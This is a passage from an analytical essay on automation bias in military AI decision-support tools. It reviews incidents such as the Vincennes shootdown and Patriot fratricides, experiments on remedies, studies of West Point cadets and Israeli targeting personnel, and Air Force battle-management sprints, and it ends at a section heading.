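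Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The investigators thought he might have held fire if he had relied only on AEGIS data. But he had not seen that data, so he could not have rejected it.

Navy medical officers suggested that stress had led the crew to distort new information to fit what they already expected. Similarly, the planners who found trenches by the river became surer that the enemy would defend it. Better displays and a protected second check might have interrupted this process, so the crew's case supports the third view, even though it is a poor example of sailors distrusting a machine.

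The inquiry is better evidence about the tapes than about blame, because the US military was investigating itself. Its reviewers also disagreed about the false report of a descent. The head of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it had decided the outcome. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

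### What experiments show about the remedies

The accident reports recommend remedies without measuring them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested several, mostly on civilians.

Training can tell people that a tool makes mistakes or let them experience those mistakes. In the crew study by Skitka and colleagues, warnings reduced only commission errors. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 people a decision aid for a simulated industrial process. Those who experienced some of its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not completely. Hawley recommends similar training for soldiers, using difficult cases that show them when to trust the system. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen the training substantially, and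 Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

A tool can also display its confidence, so that users know which advice to check. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions with an imperfect decision aid. Pilots who saw continuous updates on the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than those who knew only its overall reliability. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found a weaker benefit when online participants predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the AI did not. An intelligence officer may know much that a planning tool does not.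 The scores also have to be accurate, unlike those of the targeting system General Simpson described, which were too high.

Users who must decide before they see the advice have their own judgment to compare with it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

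Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. The extra step did not slow them down. On a planning staff, officers might sketch two ways ashore before opening the software's list, which would at least preserve an option the list left out.

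Requiring officers to write down their reasons should make them look for reasons. In the closest experiments, researchers told participants that they would have to account for their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found no such effect when the experimenters imposed accountability. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. If everyone fills in the form the same way, it could become as mechanical as the log-keeping Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

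A second check works only if it is independent. If two officers each miss 30 percent of a tool's errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent of the errors will get past both. If they read the same summary and overlook the same things, 30 percent will still get through. This may explain why two-person crews did no better than individuals. Three others aboard the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that conclusion separately. For the landing, a useful second checker would read the diplomat's report without seeing the summary.

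Slowing down gives people time to look for information and to correct what they find. It seemed to help officers in Leddo and colleagues' tank-army experiment, which involved no AI tool, although half of those who weren't rushed still missed the army. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that chatbot users need the extra time mainly to replace a wrong answer they have already rejected.

The tank-army experiment was a controlled test on soldiers, while the evidence on Patriot training comes from Hawley's observations. The other experiments used students, online participants, pilots and veterinary radiologists. Studies at West Point and of Israeli personnel, which included a test of explanations, used participants more like the people who would use these tools in war. The civilian results make it plausible that practice matters, but no remedy eliminated the problem, and some reduced one kind of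 error but not another.

### A gap in the rules

If practice decides the outcome, armed forces need rules that require good practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticize the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 for not covering decision-support tools. They argue that the software has already shaped a person's judgment by selecting which targets and options that person sees.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would require legal reviews of the tools, and records that let investigators reconstruct a recommendation. They also want people to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting.

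Their criticism concerns only the Pentagon's weapons directive. Probasco and colleagues describe the Pentagon's separate guidance on responsible AI as lengthy and detailed, and that guidance could cover a planning tool even if the directive does not.

Hawley reports that air-defence systems such as Patriot operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined and which had little effect on how the Army built or used them. Officials could claim to meet it by having "a warm body" at the controls. Extending a directive to planning software would achieve just as little if a signature counted as review. Proposals are more useful when an inspector can check compliance, for example by confirming that the records exist and that the accountable officer has passed an examination.

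### What happens to safeguards in war

Critics can also object that wartime pressure removes safeguards first, and simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a headquarters receives 120 AI-generated targets a day and reviews each one at three stages, for five minutes each time, which takes 30 hours of officers' work. If the number of targets triples and the number of officers stays the same, each review shrinks to 100 seconds. Officers then have a third of the time to notice a mistake, even though the review rule is still in force and every form is signed.

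Organizations can also drop safeguards because a system seems to be working well. The Army cut Patriot training after a war in which it thought the system had succeeded, even though it had years to prepare for the next one. A staff whose planning tool has performed well in several exercises could likewise move its training hours elsewhere.

After a disaster, there can be pressure to rely less on automation. In July 2003 an Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). By then the Air Force had forbidden Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but gave up much of Patriot's value. It did no harm only because Iraq fired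 no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop.

Supporters of the third view have a partial answer, which is to rely less on safeguards that take time during the fighting. An arrow on the Vincennes's large screens showing whether an aircraft was climbing would have taken none of the captain's time. Planning software could likewise keep the word "likely" in every summary and list the assumptions that all its options share. Commanders can set such defaults before a war, and a busy staff has little reason to switch them off. But someone still has to understand these defaults. One hurried order undid Patriot's standby setting, which was also a built-in safeguard.

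## How often military users follow wrong machine advice

A few researchers have studied automation bias using military tasks, military participants, or both. Cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of the same age. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from software rather than human officers. Both results are evidence against the idea that soldiers simply do what a machine recommends, but the studies measured different things and neither measured planning.

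The clearest figures come from identifying aircraft, a task with a definite answer.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The test had four stages:

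1. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then saw ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The picture hid some or all of a feature.
3. After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A short description presented this adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.
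4. Participants could keep their first answer or switch to the other one.

Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether each recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

The main measure was how often participants switched their answers after receiving advice, which they did 23 percent of the time. This rate measures reliance on the advice, and only some of that reliance was automation bias, because a participant who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well.

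Participants relied most on a human analyst when the description said testing had been extensive. When it said testing was still under way, they relied more on the AI than on the analyst. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer a partly tested algorithm to a partly trained analyst.

The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who score that low have little reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. Participants who identified all five correctly switched their answers in response to 18 percent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 percent among those who identified none correctly.

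### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. Someone who knows nothing about AI may distrust it, someone who knows a little may overestimate it, and someone who knows a lot should recognise its limits. Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are too confident in what they have just learned.

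The researchers scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz, practical experience and general familiarity with the subject. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest score, rose to 25 percent at intermediate scores, and fell to 16 percent at the highest.

The rise has better support than the fall. If *x* is the background score, on a scale from 0 to 1, the part of the model that depends on it is

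1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²,

and a larger value means a higher chance of switching. The expression peaks at a score of about 0.42, but roughly three quarters of participants scored 0.31 or less. For most of them, according to the model, more background in AI went with more switching. The raw averages turn earlier, near the mean score of about 0.22, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

The 16 percent figure is also an extrapolation. The published coefficients give that figure only at a score of 1, but no participant scored above about 0.9, where the coefficients give roughly 19 percent. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

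There is some evidence that knowledge of AI helped people choose when to switch answers. Among participants who did poorly in practice, those with the least background in AI corrected a mistake in about half of their switches and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the rest, which is about what random switching would achieve. As background increased, the share of corrections approached 70 percent.

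A force that gives every officer an hour's introduction to AI might therefore increase their reliance on it before improving their judgment. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time rather than testing the same people before and after teaching them about AI, so the curve may partly reflect other differences between people who know a lot about AI and people who know little.

### Cadets at West Point

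Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the earlier survey in 2022.

The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations, so they had a wide range of academic interests. The course director invited 529 of them, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45 percent completed the survey.

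In the study's main comparison, cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time and civilians 11.6 percent. The rates in its summary statistics are about twice as high, at 14 and 23 percent. Cadets switched a little more than half as often as civilians in both sets of figures, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

Cadets responded more to how well tested an adviser was said to be than to whether it was a human or an AI. They switched their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The rates for AI and human advisers were 6.5 and 6.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the cadets were reluctant to change their answers for any adviser, rather than especially wary of machines.

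Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many good uses for it. But slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people. Among civilians, the share who agreed was about 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

### Two error rates from the same trials

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only for AI advice in the five easier rounds, because participants in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They classed switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, a commission error, as automation bias.

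The study reports two pairs of rates for this error, one more than twice as high as the other. The table shows how the two pairs are related. Its fourth row is calculated from the published counts, assuming that half of the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
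| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Modelled share of wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower rates are the number of errors divided by all trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The modelled rates use only trials with wrong advice and adjust for differences between the groups, such as age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

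The higher pair better measures how often people follow wrong advice, because the lower pair gives the error rate across good and bad advice together and so depends on how accurate the AI is. If a tool were wrong 5 percent of the time, its users would make far fewer of these errors per hundred recommendations, even if they were just as willing to follow the wrong ones.

On both measures, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians. The uncertainty ranges for the modelled rates are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap is less certain because the cadets made only 20 such errors.

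### Did cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI 44.4 percent of the time and civilians 45.1 percent, an error they call algorithm aversion. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from following wrong advice does not keep them from rejecting correct advice.

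These figures may include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, which left no advice to reject. A cadet who answers "enemy", gets the same advice from the AI and keeps the answer has not rejected anything. According to the study's text, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials suggests that it covers more.

Each participant had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four of the nine conditions, for an average of 2.2 easier rounds with AI advice. That comes to about 524 trials for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the reported 516 and 1,592. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the advice would contradict the participant's first answer in only about half of those trials. The reported totals, about 2,100 together, therefore seem to include all the trials with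 AI advice, even those where the AI and the participant agreed. The test did produce cases of agreement, since a sample screen in the study's supplement shows advice, in that case from a human analyst, that matches the participant's first answer.

The cadets' practice scores support the same conclusion. When advice contradicts a cadet's first answer, it can be right only if that answer was wrong. For cadets to reject correct advice in 44.4 percent of these trials, their first answers would have to be wrong at least that often. In the practice rounds, they were wrong 23 percent of the time. The time limit and hidden features would have made the real rounds harder, but the error rate would have had to almost double to reach 44.4 percent.

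Kahn and colleagues do not describe their table this way, so this remains an inference from their numbers. If it is correct, most of the 229 cases of "aversion" among cadets were cases of agreement. Suppose cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, and half of the 516 recommendations were right:

- Cadets would have received right advice 258 times.
- In 199 of those trials it would have matched a right first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer would have rejected nothing.
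- In the other 59 it would have contradicted a wrong first answer.
- Subtracting the 199 agreements from the 229 reported cases leaves 30 real rejections.

The 30 rejections of good advice are about 6 percent of all the trials rather than 44 percent, and they are not reliably more than the 20 errors from following wrong advice. But cadets had only 59 chances to reject good advice, and they did so in about half of them. Algorithm aversion may therefore have been rare in the test as a whole but common when it was possible.

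The data are not enough to determine how common rejection was. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of 63 percent if cadets' first answers were right 70 percent of the time, and 25 percent if they were right 85 percent of the time. The similarity between cadets and civilians is also weak evidence, because measured "aversion" rises when more first answers are right. Researchers could easily resolve this by publishing separate results for advice that agreed with the first answer and advice that did not.

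### Why cadets made fewer errors

The doubt about aversion does not affect the count of wrong switches, because a participant who switches to wrong advice must have disagreed with it at first. The cadets' lower error rate is therefore the study's firmest result. Kahn and colleagues think military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, may explain it, but they say they cannot prove this.

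Another possible explanation is that cadets were much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for civilians. People who can identify an aircraft have good grounds for ignoring wrong advice that people who are guessing lack. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but these were based on only five aircraft and so measured skill roughly. The adjustment may not have fully accounted for the difference in skill.

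The groups also differed in nationality, sex, and how they were recruited. The cadets took part at their course director's request. The civilians took the survey three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reasonably argue that the task had not changed and that public understanding of AI was still at an early stage, but familiarity with AI advice has grown.

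Cadets scored higher on background in AI, but that score did not predict who made errors in a model that controlled for group. This is weak evidence against AI knowledge as the explanation. However, the model tested only whether errors rose or fell steadily with knowledge, so it would have missed a curve like the one in the nine-country survey.

A better test of training would compare cadets before and after a course, or compare half of a class that has been taught about AI errors with the half that has not yet been taught. Until someone does this, the West Point result is encouraging for the view that training decides the outcome, but does not prove it.

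### Strikes proposed by people and by software

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) comes closer to real targeting work. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military had used for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan to have participants judge intelligence about targets from either an AI tool or human analysts. It suggests that participants might either defer to the AI because it seems objective or prefer human judgment because of concerns about the AI's limits and who would answer for a mistake.

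In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants in a study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations, but he objects to how often legal scholars assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations.

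The second experiment added explanations, which show users what a recommendation is based on. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the paper, describes them as three pieces of source data for each target. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reproduces, states that explanations reduced aversion and led users to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between AI and human intelligence. Neither account gives the size of these effects, so they do not show whether the original gap was large enough to matter in a headquarters.

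Unlike the aircraft tests, the experiments also compared how AI intelligence fared against human intelligence, rather than measuring how often people followed an AI that was wrong. To see the difference, suppose officers review 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 100 proposed by software, and 20 in each group rest on bad intelligence.

| | Proposed by analysts | Proposed by software |
|---|---|---|
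| Strikes approved | 60 | 50 |
| Approved strikes based on bad intelligence | 12 | 10 |
| Share of bad proposals approved | 60% | 50% |

These officers are more sceptical of the software than of their colleagues, but they still approve half of its bad proposals. People can therefore prefer human sources and still have a serious automation bias problem.

The officers' caution is not necessarily a fault. An officer who knows that a tool is less accurate than human analysts should trust it less. The Pentagon's 2024 figures, which put Maven well behind human analysts at identifying objects, would have justified preferring the analysts. Extra caution is also sensible when many civilians could die, because a mistaken approval does more harm. Calling the officers' caution algorithm aversion in the strict sense would require knowing that the AI's intelligence was at least as good as the analysts'.

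The same difficulty applies to the explanations. A higher approval rate is an improvement if source data help officers recognize sound recommendations, but if the data merely make every recommendation look well researched, officers will approve more bad strikes as well. For example, three intercepted calls might all come from one telephone that has changed hands. An officer who reads them carefully could notice this, while one who only counts them would feel reassured. An experiment could separate these effects by including some targets for which the source data contradict the recommendation.

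### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey on AI for strategic-level decisions. The respondents were officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. They are closer to campaign planning than cadets and targeting personnel, who do not usually write campaign plans.

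He used a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random. One system might keep a person in control, for instance, while another gives the software more freedom. The researcher then works out how much each feature changes participants' judgments. This is useful because people often cannot say accurately which consideration influenced them most.

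Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control, and when it was subject to oversight, particularly international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Differences between ranks were small. Lushenko cites Miron and colleagues (2025), who found that senior British officers considered largely similar factors.

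Lushenko argues that his results contradict scholars who claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers can distinguish between systems when they have time to think. But he measured stated trust, and an officer's opinion of a hypothetical system is weak evidence of what the same officer would do with a real recommendation at the end of a long shift.

Some of the features that raised trust might encourage people to check less. An international inspection could give officers good reason to believe that a tool works as intended, but it cannot show whether a particular summary left out a report. Lushenko acknowledges that trust may be over-reliance. He also notes that leaders set norms for their subordinates, so officers may adopt a tool because their commander expects it.

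### From ten aircraft to a campaign plan

The West Point rate of 8.3 percent is far below the roughly 65 percent of wrong recommendations that students followed in the flight-simulator experiment. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the aircraft test required everyone to answer before seeing the advice. Designers of AI tools have tried this step as a remedy for automation bias. An analyst who opens a targeting screen normally sees the software's label first, so the aircraft rates may understate how often analysts follow wrong advice in ordinary use.

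The count also leaves out mistakes that the AI reinforced. If a cadet's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it, the cadet had no reason to switch, and the study recorded no automation bias. Since 77 percent of first answers were right, this would have happened about 59 times, compared with the 20 recorded errors. Those cadets would have been wrong without the AI too, but they lost a chance to reconsider.

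Some features of the experiments probably made people more careful than they would be at work. About half of the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, and participants had no history with the adviser, whereas a military staff may have used its planning tool for months and found it right nearly every time. The cadets also faced only ten aircraft and typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes, so they had little time to become tired or bored.

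Other features could have made the cadets less careful. Nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft, and their reward did not depend on accuracy. A real analyst might take longer, ask for another image or call a colleague. These differences may not cancel out, so neither 8.3 percent nor any other rate from these studies is a reasonable estimate of how often headquarters staff would follow wrong advice.

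Participants also decided alone, without a chain of command, whereas a staff officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain why to a commander who likes the tool. Kahn and colleagues note that official procedures could also instruct soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. A well-trained officer who followed such procedures would make the same errors as a careless one. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams.

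Reviewers can be sceptical of each recommendation and still make many more errors in total if AI greatly increases the number of recommendations. Shereshevsky illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If reviewers also wrongly approved targets equal to 5 percent of the human total but only 1 percent of the AI total, they would make 5 mistakes a year with the human process and about 180 with the AI.

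The results apply best to similar work, such as an analyst confirming a label on an image in a few seconds. They are a poor guide to how a staff chooses between courses of action, because several answers may be defensible and officers can argue for days. Route planning would be a useful middle case, because each leg of a route limits the next and planners have to weigh safety against what they can observe. In 2023 Mary Frame and colleagues published a study of how decision-support systems affect thinking and performance when people plan routes for gathering intelligence. Kahn and colleagues use the study to define such systems and list their military uses, not as evidence of how often people follow wrong advice.

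The West Point test could not detect omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. Participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their answer, so the test could not produce such errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious for planners who work from summaries. An experiment could give two groups of officers the same forty reports, also give one group a summary that omits the mines in the harbour, and count how many officers in each group found the mines.

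## Whether AI tools add options and test assumptions

In the aircraft and targeting experiments, people accepted or rejected recommendations one at a time. Advocates of AI planning tools claim more broadly that the tools help a staff consider more options and examine its assumptions more closely. A trial can measure whether the staff produces more plans, produces better ones, and catches false assumptions. A tool can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. In the invented landing, for example, software could draft thirty well-scheduled and otherwise feasible plans overnight that all rely on a port the host government has already decided to close.

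Researchers have mostly counted plans. They have graded them less often, and have rarely checked what happened to the assumptions.

### The Air Force's sprints

The best-known recent comparison of planners with and without software is the US Air Force's series of Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which began in April 2025. In each of the 2025 sprints, companies and a team of military programmers built tools for one narrow decision. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, used the tools in simulated combat.

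In the first sprint, battle managers had to work out which actions were possible and permitted when something appeared on the map, from attacking it to rescuing it. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh of what it was with the usual tools. The software generated three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often. Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the battle managers did the unaided round first.

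The second sprint, in summer 2025, matched weapons to targets. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software's output was 30 times that of human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, recalled a much smaller difference. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says the software produced ten courses of action in eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. Both counts could be right if they cover different tools or periods, but they suggest very different gains in the choice available to a commander. Claude added that not all the software's plans were viable. In one example he gave, it chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that would get in the way.

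In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and software planned whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, explained much of that gap in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but some problems involved a drifting naval vessel or a strange electromagnetic signal. People and software received the same briefing of about 20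 pages, with tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to work. People forgot much of it, while the best software retained everything. The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

The 97 percent is also the best result among several tools, whereas the 48 percent describes people in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results favours the machines. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the highest score would average about 93 percent through luck alone. The real advantage may still be large, but the average tool's score would be a fairer comparison.

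The Air Force judged the plans itself. In its public accounts of the sprint, it gives no scoring criteria and does not say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Expert opinion is often the only standard available, but a service that is developing the tools has an interest in the result. The third sprint was also a weak test of the error Claude had described. Its simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

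The 97 percent figure also does not show what happens when officers work with the tool. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. A battle manager might finish such a plan well, or might overlook the missing 20 percent because the rest looks complete. To find out, the Air Force would have to compare final plans from teams with and without the software, graded by judges who do not know which teams used it.

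### From one tool to three

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons or other capabilities to that action, and a third added the support needed to carry it out. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026) reports that operators acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. The Air Force's research laboratory saw a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans in the second week, but Henley gives no figures. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take.

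Combining tools also compounds their errors. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, 91 percent of plans will have no errors. If each tool is right 70 percent of the time, only 34 percent will. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), Ohlund said analysis was continuing and early trends showed faster decisions.

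In the July 2026 sprint, the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* doesn't give the number of plans or the share that were viable. Ohlund says future experiments will use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. That would make them more like campaign planning, where judges would also find it harder to agree on which plans are viable.

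The sprints have measured the number of plans and, less reliably, their quality, but the reported results do not include how often a team caught a false assumption. An organiser could easily test this by putting a wrong figure into the 20-page briefing. The software retains every detail of the briefing, which is useful when the briefing is accurate but would make the software more likely to repeat the wrong figure in every plan.

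### CADET's detailed schedules

An older experiment, which tested a planning aid called CADET, had better judging. A small American company, the Carnegie Group, began developing CADET in 1996. The user supplied a sketch of a course of action, a short written concept and two to twenty main tasks. The software then worked out supporting tasks, routes, timings, supplies, losses and likely enemy reactions. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), it could produce a schedule of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds. A planner usually needed another 5 to 30 minutes to review and correct the schedule.

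CADET's developers compared its plans with ones that Army staffs had written by hand for five scenarios. Each manual plan had taken about 16 person-hours. Nine officers graded the plans without knowing that a computer had helped with some of them, and their grades showed very little difference in quality. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) reports that the tool compared favourably with human planners. Robert Rasch, Kott and Kenneth Forbus later described another experiment, at an Army battle laboratory, that combined CADET with software for sketching courses of action. All this work dates from before about 2003, although both papers carry a later date.

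CADET therefore saved a lot of time without making the plans noticeably better or worse. It did not add options, because a person had already chosen the main idea. If the commander sketched a landing at the main port, CADET scheduled that landing.

CADET could, however, catch some false assumptions. Its developers found that planners who wanted constant drone coverage of a target often forgot the time needed for refuelling and maintenance. Suppose a drone can watch for three hours, flies an hour each way, and needs two hours on the ground. Its cycle takes seven hours, so constant coverage requires three drones. A planner who forgets the time on the ground would calculate a five-hour cycle and send two. It also checked whether supply units were close enough to support the troops, and flagged tasks that needed more resources than the force had.

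These are assumptions about distances, times and quantities, which software can calculate. CADET's estimates of battle losses were less independent of officers' beliefs. The developers started from a published method, found that its results did not match what officers expected, and changed the equations until the results matched. If all of those officers were too optimistic about attacking a defended port, CADET's estimates would have been too optimistic as well.

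### When a suggestion ends the search

DASH and CADET do not show how a machine's plan affects a person's own search. Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy studied this in 1994 with 30 airline pilots, who had to change a flight's route because of bad weather. The pilots used one of three versions of a planning tool:

- In the first, they sketched routes themselves and the computer calculated details such as fuel and arrival time.
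- In the second, they could also state what they wanted, such as a limit on turbulence, and ask the computer for a route that met it.
- In the third, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected the problem.

The researchers included situations in which the computer's model of the weather was too simple and it suggested a poor route. Pilots who saw this route at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to begin the search themselves. In 1997 the same three researchers argued that an early suggestion changes how people assess the situation, as well as how hard they look for alternatives. A pilot who has just seen a route drawn between two storms may judge the gap safer than he otherwise would.

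This study is more relevant to planners than the experiments with gauges, because the pilots were professionals comparing possible plans. It measured the quality of their choices and how they explored the alternatives, rather than how many plans the computer could draw. The studies suggest that planners should state what the plan must achieve before the software offers an answer. They do not support withholding computers from planners. Sketching every route by hand is slow, and a pilot in a hurry may miss a good route that software would find immediately.

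A staff planning the landing might therefore decide, before asking for options, that the force must survive the loss of any one port. That requirement would exclude every plan that depends on the main port, including the officers' preferred plan.

### Are the options really different?

In the second DASH sprint, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading the solutions to just one problem for ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, so commanders would in practice see only the top of a list. According to Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, the software ranked its recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

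Three hundred plans can also differ very little from one another. Software that combines six aircraft, five weapons and ten take-off times produces 300 plans for what may be the same attack.

Language models also tend to return to the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver, so asking a different company's model added less variety than one might expect. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett also found in 2025 that different models' answers to standard creativity tests resembled each other much more than different people's did.

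That research concerns models working alone. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) studied their effect on people by asking about 300 participants to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. The same could happen on a staff if five officers consult the same model before proposing landing plans.

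Prompts can reduce the problem. When Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for new product ideas in 2024, its ideas varied less than those from groups of students. Telling the model to work in stages, first listing ideas and then making them bolder and more different, made its ideas nearly as varied as the students'. Stories and products are very different from operation plans, which must account for distances and fuel. Planners should therefore check for this tendency in their own work, but these studies don't show how large it would be there.

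Models can also be inconsistent, which is easy to mistake for variety. For *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), Schroder, Raskin and colleagues adapted a commercial Palantir platform to draft courses of action for a battalion. The platform generated effective plans for some scenarios, but also misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent outputs. If a model recommends the northern port on one run and the main port on the next, a staff has two options but no reason to believe that the model compared them.

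### A measure of distinctness

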